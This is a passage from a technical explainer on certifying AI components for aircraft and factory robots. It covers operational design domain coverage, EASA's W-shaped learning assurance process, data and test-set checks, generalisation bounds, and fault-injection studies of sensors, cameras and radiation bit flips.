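| Parameter | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
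| Parts | Twelve known steel brackets, up to 2 kg | Unknown or tangled parts |
| Surface finish | Matt or brushed | Polished or oily |
| Light at the bin | 500 to 1,000 lux | Direct sunlight |
| Bin position | Within 20 mm of its mark | Tilted or damaged bins |
| Instructions | Twenty listed sentences | Any other wording |
| People | Outside the closed gate | Anyone within the arm's reach |

Machinery designers already do something similar under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. They begin by setting the "limits of the machine", which include its intended use and users, the space it needs, its service life, and factors such as the materials it handles and its surroundings. These limits give the designer of a picking cell much of the OD. The ODD adds details that affect the camera and the network, such as surface finish and light level.

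Setting a machine's limits differs from defining an operational design domain (ODD) because the designer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing into the cell to free a jammed bracket. The risk assessment must still cover that worker. Since the ODD excludes people, the network doesn't have to handle their presence, so the gate and the stop function have to protect them.

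### Dividing the domain into bins

EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but does not specify how to show it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure, also from DLR:

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of rain or snow, for example, can become one parameter, provided this does not hide a dangerous difference.
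2. Analyse how the parameters depend on each other. Some links follow exactly from physics, such as how far an aircraft can climb in ten seconds. Engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or do not matter for safety, and keep any doubtful ones. Removing combinations that are merely unlikely requires the certification authority's consent.
4. Divide the range of each remaining parameter into bins, using narrower bins where small changes matter more.
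5. Check which combinations of bins contain a test, list the rest, turn them into new tests and repeat.

The coverage ratio is:

r = required combinations with at least one test / all required combinations

Testing is complete only when r, the share of combinations tested, equals 1. Counting combinations is stricter than counting each parameter separately. For example, a team that tests wet runways at noon and dry runways at sunset has covered both surfaces and both times of day, but only two of the four combinations.

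Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has only five variables, so they did not need the grouping step.

| Variable | Range | Initial bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
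| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The initial bins give 55,296,000 combinations. The team then reduced two variables to a single bin each, which left 192,000 combinations. They argued that the previous advisory does not describe the positions of the aircraft, and the other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios.

They removed more by working out which height differences could still lead to a near collision, meaning less than 100 feet of vertical separation. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft closes about 53 feet of height per second, so with τ seconds left the largest difference that matters is:

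h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is about 630 feet, and beyond 26 seconds the whole range matters. The team also removed cases where the aircraft were moving apart vertically. These two rules cut the 192,000 combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

For tests, they used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. These rows covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows in each. After the reduction, the data covered 2,001 of 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the reduction removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that had data. Low coverage was to be expected, since the simulations weren't designed to cover the ODD. The list of 74,415 untested combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulated encounters.

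Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves every combination that matters for safety. That depends on assumptions that may not hold in service:

- The previous advisory can change the next one, so a single test per combination may leave eight of its nine values untried.
- If the other aircraft also climbs or descends, the two can close at up to 6,400 feet per minute. The whole height range then matters from about 13 seconds instead of 26.
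- Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the advice is right. If the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the other and descending, a wrong advisory to climb could bring them together.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten parameters with ten bins each give ten billion combinations, far more than anyone could photograph for a runway detector. The study is presented as a proof of concept and does not test the method on a larger ODD. The method also requires parameters that can be ordered along a scale, which suits light levels but not the wording of an instruction to a robot.

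### Other ways to measure coverage

One older measure uses the convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the test points, and counts everything inside as covered. If a team photographs runways only from 6 to 8 in the morning and from 6 to 8 in the evening, this measure also counts midday as covered. It ignores how densely the points fill the space, and it becomes hard to compute with many parameters. Drawing a sphere around each point avoids some of the empty space, but the result depends heavily on the chosen radius, and overlapping spheres can give a coverage above 100%.

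Density estimates spread each data point over its neighbourhood and add up the results, which shows where data are thin. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Hirschle and colleagues that recommends density estimates because they are easier to scale up than hulls or spheres. The analyst still has to choose how far to spread each point and what density is enough. Aircraft may rarely enter a region where data are thin, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether more tests are necessary.

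Dependence models describe which parameter values tend to occur together. One kind, the vine copula, builds the joint distribution from pairs of parameters, and ten parameters make 45 pairs. Such models help a team test likely combinations first, but they do not remove any parameters. If every combination must be tested, however unlikely, the models do not change the coverage ratio.

The closest earlier method comes from EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning. The method divides the ODD into subspaces and checks that each contains enough examples. According to Cofer (2023), the project's practical example was estimating how much useful life a component has left. Stefani and colleagues object that the project tried the check on only two kinds of category, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by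 eye. The project did not specify how small the subspaces should be.

DLR's own measure has a different weakness. It gives rare and common combinations the same weight. A test set with one case per combination is therefore a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, which requires testing each combination in proportion to how often it occurs in actual use. A team that wants to measure both coverage and failure rate needs two test sets, or a way to reweight a single set.

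### Deriving operating conditions from data

Experts may not know all the limits of a complex environment, especially how its parameters depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data.

They put a bell-shaped curve around each recorded point. With a single parameter x, the curve around point xᵢ is:

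aᵢ = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2s²)

Here s is the width of the curve. It is larger where points lie close together, so that the curves fill the small gaps between them, and smaller around isolated points. The combined score is:

a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby curves until those examples score low enough.

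The team applied this to 622,110 recorded states for a vertical collision adviser and 385,925 for a horizontal one. They already knew the correct ODDs, so they could check the results on a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of similar records, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded flights never entered large parts of either ODD.

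In another test, the team removed a region from the vertical ODD and measured the share of points from that region that each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull accepted 54.7% and the new method 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples from the region. Results were much worse on an artificial problem with five parameters and sparse data. With the standard curve widths and a fixed threshold, the derived region and the true one overlapped in at most 2.9% of their combined volume. Narrower curves raised this to as much as 59%.

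Christensen and colleagues stress that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots often flew unstable approaches during data collection, the ODD will include those approaches but exclude safe ones that were never recorded. The method also risks circular reasoning, because data will normally cover an ODD derived from them very well, whatever they leave out. It is better suited to checking an ODD that experts have written. Where the two ODDs differ greatly, the experts could look for missing data or mistaken limits. Werner and colleagues found EASA's 2024 guidance unclear on whether a developer may define the ODD from data.

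### What full coverage leaves open

A combination counts as covered once a single test falls within it, even if the network gave the wrong answer. Checking the answers makes the measure more informative, but one correct answer is little evidence about the other situations in that combination. If the network is wrong in 1% of them, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Running that many tests for each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS combinations would take about 23 million tests.

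Stefani and colleagues compare this with a known limit of ordinary software testing. A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the calculation, and the disturbance reaches the output. Visiting a bin meets only the first condition. In a neural network, similar inputs can also produce very different internal results. Two images in the same bin may show the same runway from the same distance and in the same light, and differ only in a strip of fresh tar, yet the detector may find the runway in one and miss it in the other.

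A parameter missing from the operational design domain (ODD) has no bins, so it does not count toward test coverage. Suppose the ODD for a runway detector does not mention the ground beside the runway, and every test image shows grass there. The team can still reach 100% coverage. If someone later adds the parameter with five values (grass, sand, snow, water and buildings), coverage drops to 20%, although the detector and the images are the same.

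The VerticalCAS data show the same effect. They would cover at most about 0.1% of the 55 million initial combinations if all were counted, because the other aircraft always flew level. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of parameters and the reasons for removing combinations.

Developers can make missing parameters less likely. Werner and colleagues recommend checking industry standards and data from similar systems, and tracing a sensor's signal along its whole path. For a runway camera, that means following the light from the sun to the runway, through the air and the lens, to the sensor. Each stage suggests parameters, such as wet tarmac, haze or dirt on the glass. Experts then review the list, but no calculation can show that it is complete. (Checking whether the data within each bin are good enough is a separate task, as is estimating how many kinds of failure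 remain undiscovered.)

### Unforeseen events

Defining an ODD lets a manufacturer decide in advance how to handle some conditions that would otherwise come as surprises. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants early on what a system should not be used for. If the answer includes fog, the manufacturer can forbid the use of the runway detector in fog rather than show that it works there. It would then train pilots accordingly and add a runtime monitor that warns them when visibility falls below the limit.

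It can't do this for an event that nobody thought of. Such an event may also leave every listed parameter within its range, so a monitor that checks only those ranges would not react. For example, a lorry may cross the runway in perfect weather, or a glove may fall into a bin of brackets under normal light. The detector and the robot might still cope, but the coverage figure provides no evidence that they would.

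Excluding a condition from the ODD also doesn't prevent it from occurring. A robot can stop if a lamp fails and the bin becomes too dark. But if fog forms during the last minute of an approach, the pilot or another system has to take over in the excluded conditions.

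## Checking the training data and the trained model

Once developers have defined the operating conditions, they have to collect data that matches those conditions, train a model, and show that it still works on the aircraft's computer. EASA lays out this work in its W-shaped process, the core of learning assurance.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The requirements run down the left side, from the whole aircraft to its smallest parts, and the tests run up the right side, each opposite the requirements it checks. A learned component goes through this twice, once to train the model and once to turn it into software for the aircraft, so the drawing becomes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, and EASA's 2024 guidance lists the evidence for each.

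| Step | Evidence | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Performance targets, ODD and data requirements, with expert review | Training for the wrong task or conditions |
| Data management | Origin, labels and processing history of the data | Missing conditions, wrong labels, overlap between data sets |
| Learning management | Type of network, training method and acceptable errors, chosen in advance | Targets that someone adjusts later to fit the result |
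| Training | Training curves and scores on validation data | A model that is too simple, or that memorises its examples |
| Learning verification | Scores on unused test data, analysis of failures | Poor generalisation, unstable outputs |
| Implementation | Record of every conversion and its effect | Unintended changes to the model |
| Verification on the target computer | Scores, running time and memory use on the real hardware | Different or late answers |
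| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data and tests met their requirements | Gaps in the earlier checks |
| Requirements verification | Tests of the complete system | A component that works only in isolation |

Under the 2024 guidance, EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service, so all these checks apply to one fixed set of weights. Werner (2025) points out in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that EASA leaves the choice of tools and methods to the developer, as it does with the ODD.

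### The studies with Daedalean

The W-shaped process came out of EASA's two joint projects with Daedalean. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The team examined how well neural networks generalise and how a safety assessment should account for their errors. According to Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021), this project established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible.

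The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a visual traffic detector. It covered the hardware and software that run a network, ways to explain its outputs, and the detection of unfamiliar images. Its main requirement for the later steps was that performance guarantees must still hold after the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft. Cima and colleagues also corrected a misleading passage in the first report that could be read as allowing developers to use the test data while still choosing a model.

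These projects produced a process but no approved product, and Daedalean was developing both systems commercially. The FAA later tried the process on Daedalean's landing system. Daedalean says this project included flight tests and led to a 140-page FAA report in 2022. The project aimed to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of American certification rules, and to assess camera-based landing assistance as a backup for other navigation systems. Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* says that the FAA may use the results to develop its certification policy.

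### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it has examples of all the conditions in the ODD. It is representative if those conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. The two goals conflict when a condition is rare. If low sun accounts for 0.1% of approaches, a representative set of 20,000 images contains only about 20 with low sun. That is probably too few to learn from, so developers add more. This may help training, but the set no longer matches real operation, so developers have to reweight any error rate they measure on it.

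Developers can check completeness by counting the examples in each bin of the ODD. They can also use principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to two or three, and look for empty areas on the resulting plot.

Statistical tests can check whether the proportions are right. Suppose 70% of approaches take place in clear weather, 20% in haze and 10% in light rain. A sample of 1,000 approaches should then contain about 700, 200 and 100, but the developers have 760, 190 and 50. The chi-square test adds up the differences:

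χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² / expected = 5.1 + 0.5 + 25 = 30.6

A random sample would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so this one is almost certainly not representative, mainly because it has too little rain.

The test works only for listed properties whose true proportions are known. EASA warns that the test may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. EASA suggests adding a program that estimates whether a whole data set comes from the intended conditions. Developers would check this program on data sets they know match those conditions and on data sets they know do not.

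The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) tested many such methods on three examples: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project for two years with European Union funding. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods tested could isolate even a few of these factors. The methods gave some insight into images and tables of numbers, but those for speech produced nothing useful.

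The consortium recommends combining several methods and having experts interpret the results. Objective measurement is difficult because it would require knowing exactly what happens in service and how often. In the ACAS Xu example, two ways of compensating for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation.

### Label accuracy

For most of these systems, people or programs label each training image with the right answer, such as the position of the runway's corners. Random mistakes in the test labels make a good network look worse. If a network gives the right yes-or-no answer for 99% of images and 2% of the labels are wrong, its answers will differ from about 3% of the labels, so its error rate will appear to be three times the real one.

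Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If the annotators always mark the near end of the runway ten metres too far away, the network learns the same error and still scores well on test images labelled the same way. Two annotators who work separately can catch each other's slips, but not an error in their shared instructions. Checking the labels against surveyed runway coordinates could reveal it.

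EASA also lists errors caused by using a different camera in development than in service, relying on a single source of data, and deleting supposed outliers. It therefore wants developers to be able to trace every data set to its source and reproduce each processing step.

### Keeping the test data separate

Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure how well the final version performs. A network can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

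It is easy to mix the training and test sets by accident when the images come from video. Suppose a team records 20 one-minute approaches at 30 images a second and puts a random 20% of the images in the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a test image are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of test images therefore have at least one neighbour in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later.

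A network might find the runway in 99% of images from flights it trained on, but in only 90% of images from new flights. If the team splits the images at random, the test images come from the same flights as the training images, so the score is about 99% and the measured error rate is a tenth of the real one. If the team instead trains on 16 whole flights and tests on the other 4, the expected score is 90%, though an estimate from four flights is rough. If all 20 flights went to the same airport, the network may still rely on a nearby hill or hangar, so the team should also test it at new airports.

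For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to be allocated independently and to share no data points with the other sets. Banning shared data points would not by itself prevent neighbouring frames from being split between the test set and another set, because the frames differ slightly. The guidance may permit some overlap for less critical functions.

Repeated use also spoils a test set. If a model fails a test and the developers change the training data in response, the test images have influenced the next model. EASA warns that the developers may then need a new test set.

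### What a test score guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how far the error rate in service can be from the error rate in development. The simplest one uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let E be the true error rate of a fixed model and Ê its error rate on n test cases. The developers must draw these cases independently from the same conditions as in service, and must not have used them to build the model. Then:

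probability that Ê differs from E by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate the error rate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445

The same formula, with a margin of 0.012 and a 0.1% chance of a larger error, gives the 26,393 images in Pai's braking example. The inequality is cautious because it holds for any true error rate. The usual approximation from opinion polling requires at most 9,604 cases for the same margin, and far fewer when errors are rare.

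The model must be fixed before the test. If developers test 100 finished models and keep the best, the limit has to hold for all 100, so the 2 in the formula becomes 200 and the required number of test cases, n, rises to 41,471. The cases must also be independent. If images from the same flight have a correlation of 0.8, even a long video of one flight counts as at most 1.25 independent images, so the first test would need roughly 14,800 flights.

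Hoeffding's inequality becomes impractical long before it reaches aviation's targets:

| Margin or limit | Cases needed to estimate the error rate within this margin | Error-free cases needed to show that the rate is below this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 18,445 | 300 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18 billion | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 184 trillion | 30 million |

A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many cases, because the formula divides by ε². The last column uses the earlier calculation for tests without failures, which requires only ten times as many cases but allows no mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for a moderate requirement on single images, such as Pai's limit of 0.1. The designers of other parts of the system then have to show that those parts reduce the remaining risk.

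### Bounds based on model complexity

Some bounds use the error on the training data, so they don't need a separate test set. But training uses the same data to set the weights, so the bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced, and it gets looser as the variety of these models grows.

One measure of that variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can sort into two groups in every possible way. A straight line can do this for three suitably placed points on a sheet of paper but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. EASA quotes this bound on the gap between the training error and the error in service:

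gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Each ACAS Xu network has 13,305 adjustable parameters. If d equals that number, the gap could be as much as 26 percentage points with a million training examples and δ = 0.05. In practice d is usually larger than the number of parameters, which makes the gap larger. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 1.7 billion training examples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 test cases. For an image network with ten million weights and ten million training examples, the gap could be 83 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful as a guarantee.

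The real gap is often much smaller, but the formula can't show that. The MLEAP Consortium tried several generalisation bounds and obtained precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks, which have many layers. It also warns against misreading measures based on the size of the weights, because some correlate negatively with generalisation. For now, EASA suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

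### Stability and average accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. Stability describes whether its output stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, for example through sensor noise. For a model f that estimates the runway's position, stability at an image x means:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every disturbance δ up to a chosen size

Here δ is a small change to the image and τ is the largest acceptable shift in the answer. The formula does not require the answer to be right, so a detector that always reports "no runway" counts as perfectly stable.

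To measure stability, testers can make ten altered versions of each of 1,000 images, with slight changes in noise and brightness. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 980 of the originals, but for 120 of those it misses the runway in one of the ten altered versions. If it also misses the runway in every version of the other 20 images, its accuracy on the altered images is still 96.8%, only 1.2 points lower than on the originals. Yet it is unstable on 12% of the images it first got right. Testers therefore need to count the images with at least one changed answer as well as measure average accuracy. Even then, ten samples may not include a disturbance that would make the detector fail. Mathematical proofs can cover all disturbances up to a given size, though usually only around one image at a time.

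EASA uses "stability" for ordinary disturbances and "robustness" for adverse conditions, such as snow, inputs from outside the ODD, or images designed to mislead the network. International standards on AI tend to use "robustness" for both. EASA also asks whether the training method is stable. Developers can test this by replacing some training examples or changing the random starting weights, then training again and comparing the models. If the error rate varies widely between runs, a good result may be partly due to luck.

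The MLEAP Consortium rates statistical tests as suitable for all of this. It rates formal proofs as suitable for the finished model but probably not for the much larger training program. It also points out that an accuracy of 95%, its target for detecting aircraft damage, doesn't show how the other 5% are distributed. If most of the misses were lightning strikes near the fuel tanks, the model would have a serious weakness that couldn't be seen from the average.

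### Compressing the model for the aircraft

A network trained on powerful computers may be too large or slow for the aircraft's computer. Developers can prune it by removing weights that contribute little, or quantise it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 32 shrinks ten million weights from 40 megabytes to 10. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, they can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.004. Most of these small errors normally cancel out. But if the detector reports a runway only when its score is above 0.50, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it miss the runway.

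Average accuracy may not reveal changes caused by compressing a model. On 10,000 test images, the original and compressed versions might each miss 200 runways, but 50 of those missed by the compressed version might be runways the original found. If those 50 are all in low-sun images, the compressed version is worse in the conditions that matter. Developers should therefore compare the two versions image by image.

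EASA distinguishes between changes that affect the model's behaviour and those that do not. Pruning and quantisation may affect it, so developers must assess them as part of training and learning verification. During implementation, developers can remove parts used only in training or change the number format, if the outputs stay within a tolerance they set in advance. Quantisation and a change of number format are hard to tell apart, so this tolerance matters a great deal.

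Even an uncompressed network can behave differently on another computer, because mathematical libraries may round results or order additions differently. Graphics processors, which run networks quickly, can also have unpredictable timing, and EASA says they need their own guidance. A correct answer may be useless if it arrives after the next image. Developers therefore rerun the test set on the target hardware, repeat the stability and robustness tests, and measure the longest running time. They use the new error rate in the safety assessment, because the old one was measured on a version that will not be deployed.

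### Changes since 2024

EASA's 2024 guidance left several methods open until MLEAP finished. MLEAP then supplied trial results and a six-step development plan, in which developers check performance on the target system and return to the design stage if the score drops sharply. It did not produce a single accepted test for data quality or a usable bound for deep networks.

EASA proposed detailed, non-binding specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. EASA says its draft guidance of June 2026 covers more techniques, including symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A program that learns this way in a simulator has no fixed set of labelled examples, so developers also have to check the simulator and the reward that guides the learning. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

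### Factory robots

Machinery has no close equivalent of the W-shaped process. A manufacturer that keeps the AI out of the safety function may still check its data carefully, but for commercial reasons, because dropped parts cost money.

General AI standards also cover some of these checks. The MLEAP Consortium mentions the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which applies across industries. LNE, a member of the consortium, also evaluates collaborative robots, which work close to people.

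These methods transfer easily to factory robots. Successive pictures of a bin show nearly the same brackets, so developers should put all pictures from one filling in the same data set. For a vision-language-action model, they should keep each recorded demonstration within one data set and count completed tasks instead of images. Robots are also easier to test than aircraft. At 30 seconds per task, one arm could finish 18,445 trials in about 154 hours, although someone would have to vary the parts and lighting so that the trials are not near-copies.

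The training data of a bought-in model are harder to check. For aviation, EASA lets a developer rely on the supplier's documents for the training steps. If the documents are inadequate, the developer must do the missing work, and it needs its own test set in any case. Vision-language-action models often start from networks trained on huge amounts of internet material. A robot manufacturer can hardly trace all of this material or rule out that it included published test tasks, but the manufacturer can record new test tasks in its own factory after the supplier has finished training the model.

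## Fault injection in sensors, computers and software

Checks on the data and the trained model show how an AI component performs when its equipment works, but in service, lenses get dirty, cables come loose and memory chips lose bits. Engineers study the effects of such faults through fault injection, deliberately introducing them into a system or its simulation to observe how it responds.

### Steps and outcomes

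Engineers call a planned series of injections a campaign. For each injection they:

1. choose the type of fault, its location, its start time and its duration (for example, the camera image freezes 60 seconds into an approach and stays frozen for 5 seconds)
2. run a normal task without the fault and record the outputs
3. run the same task from the same starting point, this time with the fault
4. compare the two runs
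5. put the result in one of four classes.

| Outcome | What happens | Example in a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The outputs match the fault-free run | A bit flips in memory that the program overwrites before reading it |
| Detected | The system notices the fault and reports it or switches to a backup | The image counter stops and the crew gets a warning |
| Silently wrong output | The output is wrong and there is no alarm | The detector places the runway 30 metres too far left |
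| Crash or hang | The program stops or no longer responds | The display goes blank |

Wrong outputs that trigger no warning are usually the most dangerous, because the pilot and any backup have no reason to take over. For *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues aimed a proton beam at a chip running an image classifier. In one case, the chip assigned 39 images in a row to a class that none of the test images belonged to. The program kept running at its normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual.

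Since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, engineers also have to check that the pilot or a backup has enough time to take over after a fault is detected.

When a robot model uses random sampling, two runs may differ even without a fault, which makes runs harder to compare. Engineers can fix the random numbers or repeat each test many times. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, repeated each trial at least 100 times for this reason.

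### Sensor faults

Fault injection campaigns grow quickly because each factor varied multiplies the number of runs. In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* (2024), Khan, Ivaki and Madeira simulated drones with seven types of motion sensor fault, including frozen, random, extreme and noisy readings. They injected each type into the accelerometer (which measures acceleration), the gyroscope (which measures rotation) or both, for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds, on ten different missions. That makes 7 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 840 runs, plus ten without faults.

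When a fault lasted 30 seconds, the drones completed about 10% of their missions. They completed 42.5% with a frozen accelerometer, but 5% with random accelerometer readings and 2.5% with random gyroscope readings. No drone completed a mission when both sensors froze. The 10% is an average over 210 runs, but the figure for each type of fault comes from 40 runs, so 2.5% is one completed mission.

The drones used PX4, a common open-source autopilot that relies on conventional software, but a learned component would depend on the same sensors. A mission counted as completed only if the drone neither crashed nor switched to its emergency mode. The completion rate therefore treats a controlled emergency landing like a crash and can't show how many runs ended dangerously. All the faults began 90 seconds after take-off, so the campaign did not test sensor failures that begin during landing.

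Engineers can imitate a dirty lens by drawing blurred spots on the images. The spots should stay at the same pixels in every image, because dirt stays in place on the glass while the scene moves. Random noise that changes with each image would be a different and often easier test.

A bias is a constant error, such as an altimeter that always reads 80 feet too high. Comparing two sensors can reveal it. If a system raises an alarm when two altimeters differ by more than 100 feet, engineers inject biases of 20 feet, 40 feet and so on to confirm that the alarm goes off at the right point. They then check that the aircraft can still fly safely with the largest error that does not trigger it. When two altimeters disagree, the computer can't tell which one is wrong, but with a third it can use the two that agree. A system that relies on one sensor can't make this comparison. In each of the two Boeing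 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software acted on a single faulty sensor.

The effect of a fault also depends on where it enters the system. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that also receives a report of the arm's position. The model's success rate stayed at 97% even when this report was completely corrupted, probably because the model could locate the arm in the camera images. But when the same kind of noise caused a 2-centimetre error in the position estimate in the controller, the program that carries out the movements, success fell from 96% to 47%. Extra training on altered images did not help with faults that did not show in the camera images.

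### A robot with a failed camera

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from Nvidia. Each model controlled a simulated arm using one camera that viewed the whole scene and another on the wrist. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the model's outputs moved the arm and so changed the next images it received. The team either blacked out one camera's image or repeated its last image indefinitely, with 450 runs per condition.

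π0.5 and GR00T normally completed nearly all their tasks. With a black scene image, π0.5 completed 29% and GR00T 52%, while a black wrist image reduced both to 12 or 13%. Frozen images reduced success more, to between 6 and 9% when the scene camera froze and to less than 4% when the wrist camera froze.

These success rates do not show how roughly the arm behaved. The team also measured contact, force and joint speed in sets of 150 runs. The results for π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start were:

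| Share of runs | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A black image changes the model's commands immediately. A frozen image looks normal, so for the first 20 steps the commands were almost the same as in a fault-free run, but between steps 50 and 79 they were almost unrelated to the fault-free commands. A likely reason is that the frozen image never shows the arm reaching the object, so the model keeps commanding more movement.

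The results also depended on when the fault started. When the wrist image froze only after the gripper had closed on the object, π0.5 still completed 69% of its tasks. With faults starting at that stage, the model dropped the object in 4% of runs with a black wrist image and 2% with a frozen one. A version of π0.5 that did not receive the arm's joint positions dropped it in 29% of runs with a black image.

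Suh and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials for each condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with no injected fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Training the model on black images improved its success in some conditions but could also increase unwanted contact. A developer who measured only completed tasks might therefore choose a change that makes the robot more dangerous to people nearby.

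### Bit flips from radiation

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce neutrons, which can flip a stored bit in a computer chip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It does not damage the chip, but the wrong value remains until the computer corrects or overwrites it. At 40,000 feet and high latitudes, an aircraft receives about 500 times as many neutrons as a computer at sea level in New York.

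Conventional flight computers are also vulnerable. In November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data on A320-family aircraft (Airbus, 2025). Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need a correction. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, traces the problem to a computer that moves the elevators and ailerons, where radiation could cause a single-event upset.

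Testers can reproduce many years of exposure in a short time by placing a chip in a neutron beam. They calculate the error rate in two steps:

sensitivity = number of errors / neutrons per cm² received

error rate per hour = sensitivity × neutrons per cm² per hour in service

If a chip makes 50 errors while receiving 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm², its sensitivity is 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level in New York, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, so the chip's error rate is 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 500 times as many neutrons, the rate rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

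Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* on a chip that can run both ordinary programs and an AI accelerator, a circuit that speeds up neural networks. They estimated that at 40,000 feet above New York, the ordinary programs would run for at least 148 months between failures, but an image classifier on the accelerator would run for only 4.

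About 95% of the classifier's errors changed the numbers in its output but not the class it reported. If those errors are ignored, the average time between failures rises to 87 months (about 64,000 hours), a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is still above aviation's limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for major failures, so the chip would need extra protection if a wrong answer could cause a major failure.

Radiation can also interrupt a chip's operation without causing a wrong answer. When NASA exposed an AI accelerator card to a beam of heavy ions, the most common effect was a fault in the card's connection to the host computer.

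### What a flipped bit does to a weight

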